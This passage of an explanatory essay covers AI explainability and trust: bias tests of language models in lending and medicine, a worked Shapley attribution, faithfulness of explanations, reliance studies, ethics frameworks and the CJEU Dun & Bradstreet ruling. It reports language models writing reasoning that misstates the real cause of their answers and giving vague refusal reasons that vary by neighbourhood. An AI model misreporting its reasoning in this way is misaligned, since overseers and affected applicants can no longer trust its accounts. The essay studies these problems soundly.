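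When given the same application under four names, these models described the exercise as a fairness test 89 per cent of the time and always ranked the candidates equally. The researchers therefore disguised other tests by mixing in applications of varying quality. In those tests, the models offered that description unprompted only 2 per cent of the time and still showed no detectable preference. This makes the result more convincing, but the study used just 12 basic profiles in each field and could have missed small effects, especially in lending and triage.

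Other medical evidence is less reassuring. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie, on diagnosis, treatment decisions and other clinical tasks. Bias varied with the model and the task. Qwen, for example, recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and rated women as needing less pain medication.

### Bias in the reasons for refusing a mortgage

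Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, found much larger gaps in lending than Vohra and Ravikiran did. They made 8,373 pairs from real mortgage applications that lenders had refused in 2023. One version of each pair kept the applicant's actual neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the other substituted a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were the same in both.

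Three of four small, downloadable models refused the first version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 per cent of applications, compared with 34.0 per cent when the same applications listed a white neighbourhood. Both versions stated the neighbourhood's minority share and left out credit scores, which may have led the models to give the neighbourhood more weight than they would with a full application. The study didn't test the larger models that lenders are more likely to use.

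Instructions had unpredictable effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner, and warning that using neighbourhood demographics would be illegal, raised the gap to 14.1.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. Among New York applications that it refused in both versions, it cited "other" as a reason 51.3 per cent of the time when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 7.7 per cent when it was white. American rules require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. An applicant who is told that her income is too low for her debts can correct a mistake or pay off some debt, but she won't know what to change if the reason given is "other".

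## What an explanation shows about a system

A specific reason for refusing a mortgage, such as "debts too high for income", helps the applicant only if her debts led to the refusal. If one program made the decision and another wrote the reason afterwards, the reason may sound sensible but be wrong.

Many researchers hope that explanations will help people decide which AI systems to trust. Whether an explanation can help depends on where it comes from and whether the reader can judge it.

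### "What", "how" and "why"

NIST separates three properties by the questions they help to answer. The loan examples are illustrations.

| Property | Question | For a refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What happened? | The bank says that a program scored the application, and which records it used |
| Explainability | How did the system reach the decision? | The bank describes how the model combined income, debts and other facts |
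| Interpretability | Why did it decide this, and what does that mean for the user? | The applicant's debts are high for her income, so the bank expects her to struggle with repayments |

A system can have one of these properties without the others. If a bank published every number in its model, an applicant would have plenty of information about what happened but still not know why. NIST also points out that a transparent system isn't necessarily accurate, secure or fair.

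Many researchers call a model "interpretable" if people can follow its workings directly, which is closer to what NIST means by "explainability". "Readable" is a clearer word for such models.

### Models that people can read

A readable model might be a short list of rules, or a score that adds points for missed payments and subtracts them for years in the same job. An applicant could work out her own result by hand. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use readable models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives.

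Rudin thinks that, despite the usual objection, readable models are often no less accurate than others when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and income. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the method would have.

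Her main example is COMPAS, the American courts' reoffending score. According to Rudin, three rules about age and number of past crimes predict reoffending equally well. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If the people who enter them make a mistake 1 per cent of the time, the chance that a form contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

A judge with a readable model could also see which factors it leaves out. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

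Her case is weaker for photographs, where opaque models are much more accurate. It also faces a commercial obstacle, because a company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone could copy.

### A feature attribution, worked through

When a model is too complex to read, developers can add a second program that explains its outputs afterwards. For images, the explanation is often a saliency map, which highlights the areas that most influenced the output. For other data, it's often a feature attribution, which shows what share each input contributed to the output.

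One common method of attribution comes from game theory. In 1953 Shapley proposed a way to divide a payout among players who had earned it together. *Shapley Values* describes how researchers apply this to a model. They treat the facts about a case as the players, and the payout is the difference between the model's prediction for that case and its average prediction.

Suppose a model estimates a loan applicant's risk of default at 50 per cent, when the average for all applicants is 20 per cent. It uses three facts about her: her low income, her high debts and her neighbourhood. The method divides the extra 30 percentage points among these facts by calculating what the model would predict from only some of them, filling in the others with values from other applicants and averaging the results.

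| Facts included | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Income | 26% |
| Debts | 30% |
| Neighbourhood | 24% |
| Income and debts | 44% |
| Income and neighbourhood | 32% |
| Debts and neighbourhood | 34% |
| All three | 50% |

The effect of a fact depends on which facts were added before it. Adding her income first raises the risk by 6 points, from 20 to 26, but adding it after her debts raises it by 14 points, from 30 to 44, because in this model a low income raises the risk more for someone who owes a lot. The Shapley value of a fact is its average effect over every possible order.

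| Order | Income | Debts | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debts, neighbourhood | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Income, neighbourhood, debts | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Debts, income, neighbourhood | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Debts, neighbourhood, income | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Neighbourhood, income, debts | 8 | 18 | 4 |
| Neighbourhood, debts, income | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| **Average** | **11** | **14** | **5** |

The bank can now say that her debts contributed 14 points, her income 11 and her neighbourhood 5, which add up to 30, as they should. But leaving out her low income and keeping the other two facts lowers her risk by 16 points, to 34 per cent, not by 11 points, to 39 per cent, as she might conclude from the attribution. The attribution also doesn't show whether the model is right to count her neighbourhood against her.

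Attributions can still help test a suspicion. Durán and Pozzi discuss a 23-year-old man from Vietnam whom a model classified as having a low income, even though he had $14,000 in capital gains. In the data, only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 have a low income, so an observer might suspect that the model was using his origin. A related attribution method showed that his marital status, relationship and education had mattered most. This counts against the model having used his origin directly, though education could still stand in for it.

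### Whether the explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Developers sometimes train a program on explanations written by people so that it can write similar ones for a model's decisions. These may be very convincing, but the training doesn't guarantee that they describe what the model did.

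Rudin argues that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards can never be completely faithful to it. If the explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be a readable version of the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which cases are wrong.

This is a good argument against presenting a simple imitation as the whole truth about a complex model, but it doesn't rule out true statements about part of the model. A statement such as "The decision would have been the same in any other neighbourhood" can be entirely correct without reproducing the rest of the calculation.

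Two models can also give the same outputs for different reasons. ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce much of the output of one that doesn't. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

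The Shapley values above are faithful in a limited sense. They are calculated from the model's own predictions, so they correctly describe how its output changes when facts are added, but not the steps inside the model that cause those changes.

### From explanation to warranted trust

The argument that explanations support trust goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation reveals the reasons for a system's output.
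2. Good reasons are evidence that the system is trustworthy.
3. Trust that rests on this evidence is therefore warranted.

The idea of warranted trust comes from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020). They leave aside most of the extra factor that philosophers look for in trust and call a system trustworthy if it can keep to a particular "contract", such as diagnosing correctly or not discriminating by race. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic program because its screens look professional. A company with a large budget may produce both good screens and good diagnoses, so she might never be disappointed. Her trust would still be unwarranted, because she would trust the program just as much if its diagnoses were bad.

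Researchers can test whether people's trust in a system is warranted by measuring that trust, secretly making the system worse, and measuring again. For example, doctors might follow 80 per cent of a program's advice when it is usually right. Much of their trust was warranted if they follow only 50 per cent after the researchers make the program worse, but very little of it was if they still follow 78 per cent.

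*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. For example, the doctor who trusts a good program because she admires its screens trusts it about as much as she should, but the same reasoning would mislead her about the next program.

Jacovi and colleagues think that an explanation produces warranted trust only if the user understands the system's true reasoning and that reasoning matches what the user already considers sound. An explanation can also produce warranted *distrust*, which is a success if the system is bad. It can even make a poor system useful. Suppose a credit model correctly assesses 90 per cent of salaried applicants and 10 per cent of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each. Overall, it does no better than a coin toss. A loan officer who learns this can use the model for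 salaried applicants and ignore it for the rest.

### Convincing explanations that are not faithful

The argument fails if the explanation doesn't report the real reasons. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) defends explanations added afterwards but also collects much of the evidence against them. In one study, explanation programs produced reassuring accounts of untrained models. In another, people reported similar levels of trust whether they received real explanations or "placebic" ones, which contained no information about the output.

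By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, trust based on such explanations is unwarranted. An explanation that looks just as good for an untrained model can't help anyone tell a competent model from one that has learned nothing. Rudin gives a similar example with saliency maps. For a photograph of a husky, the map of evidence for "husky" looked almost the same as the map of evidence for "flute". Developers who show only the map for the correct answer make both the model and the map look better than they are.

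*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. A refused applicant who knows she has no explanation can demand one, but if she has a false one, she may spend a year paying off debts that had nothing to do with the refusal. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue in itself.

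Durán and Pozzi add that someone has to check the explaining program too, because it may be biased or its owner may have adjusted it to give flattering answers. If the check relies on another explaining program, that one needs checking as well. They conclude that users must either keep checking endlessly or accept one of the programs without a good reason. They overlook a third option, testing an explanation against the model's behaviour. If the bank says that the neighbourhood made no difference, an auditor can change the neighbourhood on the application and run it again.

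### Reasoning that language models write out

Language models can write their own explanations. Many produce a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. The model generates these steps word by word, like any other text, even though they often read like a record of how it reached its answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that the steps can misrepresent the reasons for an answer.

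Researchers can't directly observe whether written reasoning is faithful, so they test it in other ways. In one test, they add a detail to a question that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. If the model then switches from A to B and its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. In another, they delete or alter some of the written steps. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on those steps.

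The two tests can give different results for the same answer. Suppose the professor's note leads the model to write an argument for B and then answer B based on that argument. Altering the argument would change the answer, so the answer depends on the written steps, but those steps omit the note that led the model to argue for B. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, reports that different measures rest on different assumptions, that their results vary across tasks and models, and that how to validate them remains an open problem. A single "faithfulness" percentage for a model's reasoning therefore means little without a description of the test.

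The 2026 mortgage experiment is a simple test of the first kind, applied to brief reasons instead of a chain of thought. The two versions of each application differed only in the neighbourhood, so the neighbourhood influenced how often Mistral-7B gave "other" as its reason, and a reader couldn't learn this from the word "other". The result doesn't show that the neighbourhood caused those refusals, because the model refused both versions.

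Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a test that doesn't require access to the model's internal workings. An AI agent should record, with each important choice, what would have made it choose differently. For example, a programming agent might report that it kept the newer version of a file because the older one relied on a service that no longer existed. A reviewer could restore the service and see whether the agent now kept the older version. If it did, the stated reason would at least be a good guide to the agent's behaviour. Lumbroso's examples come mostly from his work with AI systems, and he acknowledges that they aren't controlled evidence that the method improves results.

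### Faithful explanations that users can't judge

Even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't help someone who can't tell good reasons from bad ones. Jacovi and colleagues use the example of a small decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Anyone can follow the tree, but if the questions concern a specialist subject, a layperson can't tell whether they are the right questions, and so gains no warranted trust by reading them.

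Specialists are in a better position, as a case from medicine shows. Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate one, a neural network, gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. Asthma patients in the records had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could safely go home might have killed people. The researchers preferred less accurate models that they could read and correct.

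Doctors could recognise the mistake because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Someone with false beliefs could miss a mistake even when the explanation is faithful. In 2016 Wu and Zhang built a neural network that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from their faces, using features such as the curve of the mouth and the distance between the eyes. An explanation could faithfully show that the network classified a man as a criminal because of the curve of his mouth. Most people would see that as a reason to reject the system, but someone who believed that criminals have a distinctive look would find it reassuring. When a system's reasoning matches what the user considers sound, that is evidence of trustworthiness only if the user has good judgement.

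### Testing without understanding

Some philosophers think that people can be justified in believing a system's output without knowing how the system produced it. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) develops this view for computer simulations and calls it computational reliabilism. A simulation of the climate or an epidemic involves far more steps than a person could check in a lifetime. Durán and Formanek argue that people are still justified in believing its results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Similarly, the next espresso from a reliable machine will probably be good, even if the customer has never seen inside the machine.

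Their evidence for reliability comes from four sources:

- **Verification and validation:** checking that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and that its results match measurements of the world
- **Robustness analysis:** checking whether differently built models give the same result, as when researchers compared two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy
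- **A history of success and failure** with similar simulations
- **Expert knowledge**, which they consider a weak source on its own

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning. Jacovi and colleagues also allow for this kind of evidence. They compare relying on it to trusting a doctor because of her long record of correct diagnoses rather than the reasons she gives.

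Physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium helps people with mood disorders. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, treats such drugs as the best objection to its position. The comparison is persuasive, but it sets a high standard, because patients accept lithium on the basis of trials that compared people who took it with people who didn't. Showing that a program's answers match old diagnoses is much weaker evidence. The closest equivalent would be a trial comparing how patients do under doctors who use the program and under doctors who don't.

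Durán and Pozzi's complaint about endless checks also applies to this view. Durán and Formanek say that each source of reliability must itself be reliable, and admit they can't say where this chain ends. Both approaches must take something on trust, though independent kinds of evidence make a shared mistake less likely.

### What accuracy tests miss

A test result predicts future performance only if the test resembles real use. The face classifier shows how misleading a result can be when it doesn't. Wu and Zhang reported about 95 per cent accuracy on about 1,850 photographs, roughly 730 of them of people they counted as criminals. If the classifier were right 95 per cent of the time for both groups, it would correctly flag about 694 criminals and wrongly flag about 56 others, so 93 per cent of the people it flagged would be criminals.

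Now suppose the police use it on 10,000 passers-by, of whom 100 are criminals. It flags 95 of the criminals and 495 of the other 9,900 people:

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

The classifier hasn't changed, but five out of six people it flags are innocent. Its accuracy might also fall on faces that differ from those in the test, and Durán doubts that the reported figure would hold on a larger and more varied set of photographs.

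Averages can also hide rare failures. Durán and Pozzi imagine a cancer program that is usually right but tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy. The program is still reliable under computational reliabilism's definition. It isn't clear how many such mistakes, or how serious a single one, should lead a hospital to reconsider. Durán and Pozzi also worry that researchers may give too much weight to the few indicators they have, because they rarely have all the relevant evidence.

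Even a perfect accuracy test would not reveal other wrongs. The flaw in the hospital risk score that disadvantaged Black patients was that it predicted costs at all, so checking the accuracy of those predictions would not have exposed the problem. To notice it, people had to know what the score predicted, but they didn't need to see inside the model. A court that convicted people because of their noses would violate their right to a fair trial even if all of them were guilty.

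*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* argues that if neither doctor nor patient can know why a program recommends a treatment, the patient can only accept or refuse it, which threatens to bring back the paternalism that medicine has tried to leave behind. For example, a woman who would rather keep her fertility than gain a slightly better chance of survival needs to know whether the program accounts for that preference.

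Durán answers part of this objection by denying that accuracy alone makes a system reliable. He says that Wu and Zhang had no justification for calling someone a criminal on the basis of facial features, however well their program classified photographs. Reliability also requires sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other researchers. That seems right, but those researchers need to know that the program uses faces. Computational reliabilism doesn't require a readable model, but it still requires a good deal of transparency in NIST's sense.

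### What explanations do to people's decisions

Early experiments on whether explanations help people use AI well had discouraging results. As Lumbroso recounts, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Follow-up work in 2023 found that feature attributions had this effect, while explanations that showed similar examples led to better decisions. In 2025 Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People did better when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency in the answer.

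Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. The correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this figure gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in trust. They call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract, but it is weak by the thresholds in their paper. The studies' results also varied more than chance would explain.

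Even a strong correlation would not have shown that explanations work. Most of the studies asked people how much they trusted a system, and Atf and Lewis didn't compare the answers with how much trust the system deserved. They describe an experiment on claims about COVID-19 in which explanations increased trust more for false claims than for true ones. In another study they mention, users of a carbon-footprint tool in Vienna cared more that researchers, not a company, had made it than about detailed explanations of its calculations.

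A better measure is whether people rely on advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured this. In ten of them, participants answered alone, saw the AI system's advice and then answered again. When the advice differed from a participant's first answer, researchers counted how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right kept their answer despite incorrect advice.

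An invented example shows why both counts are necessary. A participant judges 100 cases without explanations and 100 similar cases with them:

| First answer and advice | Cases | Right in the end, no explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Person wrong, advice right | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| Person right, advice wrong | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
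| **Total** | **100** | **73** | **79** |

With explanations, her accuracy rises from 73 to 79 per cent, just below the 80 per cent she would have scored by copying the advice every time. She also follows bad advice in five cases out of ten, up from two. She has become more willing to agree, without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

Raees and Papangelis, summarizing the 22 studies, list both feature attributions and example-based explanations as having no effect on appropriate reliance. This conflicts with the better results for examples in 2023, so the type of explanation is probably not all that matters. Second opinions helped, and so did "cognitive forcing", making people think before they see the advice. A hospital could do this by requiring doctors to record their own diagnosis first.

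The most encouraging result comes from a study by Senoner and colleagues, which Hatherley and colleagues cite in defence of explanations. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI system provided a saliency map with its advice. With the map, they were more likely to follow the advice when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This is one study of one task, but its participants were specialists, while 20 of the 22 studies in the 2026 review used people without relevant expertise. A radiologist can look at the highlighted patch of lung and decide for herself whether it contains a lesion.

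## How frameworks join ethical principles to explanation

Most frameworks for trustworthy AI say that a refused loan applicant should get an explanation, even though she has little to check it against, unlike a radiologist who can look at the X-ray. Their main reason is that nobody can apply principles such as fairness to a system without knowing something about how it works and who is responsible for it. They rely less on the claim that explanations improve people's decisions, for which the evidence is mixed.

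### Four principles from medicine and a fifth

Medical ethicists often work with four principles that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. Beneficence means doing good, and non-maleficence means avoiding harm. Autonomy is the patient's right to decide about her own treatment, and justice concerns how a society shares out care. The principles can conflict. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, her doctor cannot both respect her autonomy and give the treatment that beneficence favours.

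Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) adapted this list to AI in *AI4People*. They compared six sets of AI principles, including one from a House of Lords committee and one from the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, researchers and campaigners. Most of the 47 principles in these sets fitted under the four medical headings. But all six sets also mentioned a need to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone to account for them. Floridi and his colleagues combined these demands into a fifth principle, explicability, which consists of intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

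They argue that the other four principles depend on this one:

- To tell whether a system is beneficial or harmful, people have to understand what it is doing to society.
- To hand over a decision freely, they have to know how the system would act in their place. Autonomy here includes the power to take the decision back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.
- For a system to be just, someone must answer for bad outcomes, and that takes some understanding of why they happened.

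As the cases of lithium and the hospital risk score show, people can find out what a drug or a program does without knowing how it works inside. The argument about benefit and harm therefore supports telling people what a system predicts and how it affects them more than it supports explaining every output. Autonomy and justice give stronger reasons for explaining outputs. A bank manager can't sensibly hand loan decisions to a program if she doesn't know what it takes into account, and an applicant can't show that a refusal was mistaken if nobody will tell her the reasons for it.

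Much of the practical advice in *AI4People* concerns accountability. Floridi and colleagues recommend that people be able to get "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of socially significant decisions, and that courts be able to examine the algorithms behind them. They also suggest an ombudsperson who would arrange audits of allegedly unfair uses of AI. They would make liability insurance compulsory for some products, so that less reliable systems cost more to insure and therefore to buy.

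### The European guidelines, from principles to a checklist

The European expert group published its final guidelines less than five months after *AI4People* appeared. Floridi and several of his co-authors were members of the group. The guidelines go from the general to the specific in four steps:

1. Trustworthy AI has three components: it is lawful, ethical and robust.
2. The ethical component rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.
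3. Seven requirements turn the principles into things that a system and its owners must do.
4. An assessment list turns the requirements into questions that an organisation can answer about its own system.

Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, report that other frameworks word their principles differently but agree on these four. The expert group's 2018 draft kept all five principles from *AI4People*, but the final text dropped beneficence. Part of it survives in the requirement on societal well-being, under which AI systems should benefit all human beings, according to the European Commission's summary. Still, a principle of preventing harm doesn't by itself require a bank to ask whether its scoring program benefits anyone.

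The table applies the seven requirements to a program that has refused someone a loan. The middle column gives the principle that the guidelines mainly link to each requirement, and the questions are examples.

| Requirement | Principle | A question about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Autonomy | Could a loan officer have overruled the score? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | Would the same application get the same score tomorrow? |
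| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | Was the bank entitled to the records it used, and are they correct? |
| Transparency | Explicability | Does the applicant know that a program scored her, and can the bank explain the result in terms she understands? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Does the program unfairly mark down people from her district? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness and prevention of harm | What happens to the district if every bank refuses its residents? |
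| Accountability | Fairness | Can an auditor examine the program, and can she get a wrong refusal reversed? |

Only one row is mainly about explanation, but the applicant would need information to pursue almost any of the others. She can't object to an incorrect record, for instance, unless she knows that the bank used it. This is how explicability supports the other principles.

The guidelines acknowledge that developers can't always explain why a model produced a particular output. In those cases, they call for other measures, such as keeping records that let an auditor trace what happened. They say the need for explanation depends on the context and on how serious a mistake would be, so it is greater for parole decisions than for shopping recommendations.

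Organisations tried out the assessment list from June to December 2019 and sent the Commission their comments. The final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, followed in July 2020. Developers and users of AI fill it in themselves.

### NIST puts accuracy at the base

NIST's 2023 framework, which the institute is now revising, starts with characteristics of AI systems instead of ethical principles. It lists seven. "Valid and reliable" is at the base of the framework's diagram because it is a necessary condition for trustworthiness. For example, a program that can't tell good borrowers from bad ones isn't trustworthy, even if the bank explains it well. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside all the others, because people need information about a system to find out whether it has them. "Explainable and interpretable" is one of the other five, along with safety, security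 and resilience, privacy, and fairness.

NIST thus separates accountability from explainability, which Floridi and his colleagues joined. It says that accountability "presupposes transparency", but not that it presupposes explainability. A bank could take responsibility for an opaque model by recording who approved it and how they tested it, and by compensating people it wrongly refused. Another bank could use a score with three simple rules but have no office that deals with complaints. The separation is useful because it lets us describe each situation easily, whereas "partly explicable" would cover either.

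Frameworks disagree about where accountability belongs. *AI4People* makes it half of explicability, the European guidelines link it to fairness, and Kowald and colleagues put it under prevention of harm. The difference is partly one of classification, but it can affect what a company does. A company that treats accountability as part of explanation may think it has done enough once it has sent an applicant the reasons for its decision. If those reasons are wrong, the applicant also needs someone with the power to change the decision.

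### Whether the decision or the tool needs explaining

The guidelines' contrast between shopping and parole is close to an objection that Robbins (2019) develops in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*. When his daughter hits her brother, Robbins demands a reason, but when she suddenly starts to dance, he doesn't mind if she can't give one. The need for an explanation comes from the hitting, so it would be a mistake to conclude that children must be explicable. Similarly, a loan refusal needs an explanation whether a person or a program made it, while a move in the board game Go doesn't. Some principles require explanations only when AI significantly affects someone. Robbins replies that once someone specifies which decisions those are, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI.

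This seems right about where the need for an explanation comes from, but the tool still matters. A loan officer who refuses someone can at least try to give reasons afterwards. A bank that uses an opaque model has to consider, before it takes applications, whether anyone will be able to explain the results. Robbins accepts this and draws a stricter conclusion than most frameworks do. He thinks no decision that requires an explanation should be left to machine learning, and that banks wanting to automate loans should use rules written by people.

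Robbins also argues that a general principle would deprive people of useful systems. One program listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognises 93 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and does so about 30 seconds sooner on average. It can't explain its results, but Robbins thinks it can't do harm, because if it misses a case, the operator is no worse off than without it.

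In a footnote, however, he mentions the worry that operators may come to assume there is no heart attack unless the program reports one. The Uber operator's inattention shows that this is plausible. An operator who would have recognised a cardiac arrest on her own might then miss it, and the program would have made things worse. So to establish that a use is low-risk, people have to look at how operators behave with the program as well as at its task. An explanation of each result might not help with that.

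Robbins's example of a program that classifies photographs of moles has a similar problem. He says that a "malignant" label leads only to a biopsy, and that doctors can hardly put into words what a malignant mole looks like. But a "benign" label can lead doctors to skip the biopsy and leave a patient with cancer untreated. Robbins also notes that the program performs worse on dark skin. He is right that explanations wouldn't reveal this, since the program doesn't use skin colour as a reason for its labels, but testing its accuracy separately for each group of patients would reveal it.

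### Robbins's catch-22

The "catch" in Robbins's title is a dilemma about explanations. Suppose a loan program explains that it refused someone because she is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A loan officer can reject this explanation only because she already knows that height and skin colour are unacceptable grounds. She can accept an explanation based on savings, debts and rent because she knows these are relevant. But if she already knows which considerations are acceptable, the bank could write them into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning.

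The weak point is the step from knowing which considerations matter to knowing how much each one matters. A loan officer may be sure that income and debts are relevant without knowing how they combine. In the earlier Shapley example, a low income counted for much more when the applicant also had high debts. A model can learn this interaction from thousands of past loans, but few officers could write it down in advance. People can also recognise a bad reason without a complete list of good ones.

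The readable models that Rudin recommends are a third option besides opaque models and handwritten rules. They learn their weights from data, and a loan officer can still see those weights.

The dilemma is more convincing where nobody knows what a good reason would be. Robbins mentions a program that explains each brushstroke in a modern painting, and a diagnosis based partly on the exact colour of a patient's eyes. A doctor who read the explanation for the diagnosis couldn't tell whether to accept it. She could test whether eye colour predicts the disease, but until she did, the explanation wouldn't justify the diagnosis.

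*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* defends the explainability requirement based on what decision-makers need, whereas earlier defences concentrated on the people affected. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) take the other side in *Justifiability and AI*. They give priority to whether a decision can be justified, and regard explanations produced afterwards as rationalisations.

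### Whether a means can be a principle

Some critics accept that explanations matter but deny that explicability belongs on a list of ethical principles. They argue that people want explanations only as a means to other ends. In their view, a hospital that must avoid harm and respect its patients' choices must already give any explanations those duties require, so a fifth principle adds nothing. They compare explicability to good record-keeping, which is just as necessary in medicine but isn't listed as an ethical principle alongside justice.

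One reply is that the four medical principles aren't ultimate either. They sit between general moral theories and the details of practice. A utilitarian might respect patients' choices because this usually makes their lives go better, while a follower of Kant might do so because people are entitled to govern themselves. If autonomy can rest on something deeper and still be a principle, so can explicability, which connects technical facts about a system with moral demands on it. Another defence treats explicability as a prima facie duty, which, like the duty to keep promises, holds unless a weightier duty overrides it.

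The philosopher Christian Herzog argued in 2022 against the view that "whatever heals is right". He thinks explicable systems strengthen the other principles in the conversation between doctor and patient, and help doctors improve medical knowledge over time. These are good reasons to want such systems, but a critic could accept them and still call explicability a means to an end.

If explicability is only a means, a bank that is satisfied that its program is accurate and fair may refuse an applicant without giving its reasons. If explicability is a prima facie duty, the bank must explain the refusal unless it can show a weightier reason not to. Treating it as a duty is better for the applicant, because she can't check whether the bank has met its other obligations, and the bank has an interest in believing that it has.

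### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European law gives some people a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, and it entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this included a right to an explanation of the particular decision, until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in February 2025 that it did.

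The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). One Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving her meaningful information. Another court, which had to enforce that decision, then asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

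According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

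The words "actually applied" exclude explanations that sound plausible but aren't faithful. Someone still has to check whether an explanation is faithful, and the full judgment, the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), lists verifying the accuracy of the information among its subjects.

Robbins thinks an explanation should go mainly to the person who uses the tool. A loan officer can judge whether a given debt-to-income ratio justifies a refusal, but most applicants can't. The CJEU's explanation is for the applicant, so that she can understand the decision and challenge it. She can do this without a banker's expertise. If the explanation mentions a debt she paid off last year, she is more likely than the bank to notice the error.

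The case also shows that when two companies are involved in a decision, it can be unclear which is responsible. The operator refused the contract because of a score it might not have been able to explain, since Dun & Bradstreet had produced it without refusing anyone itself. An earlier ruling, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, largely resolves this problem. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The agency then can't avoid its duties by saying that its customer made the decision.

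### What one applicant could learn

It is easy to describe how different data would have changed the result for the applicant in the Shapley example. The model estimated her risk of default at 50 per cent from her low income, high debts and neighbourhood. The table shows the model's average estimate when other applicants' values replace one of these facts, and what the bank would then decide under two possible limits.

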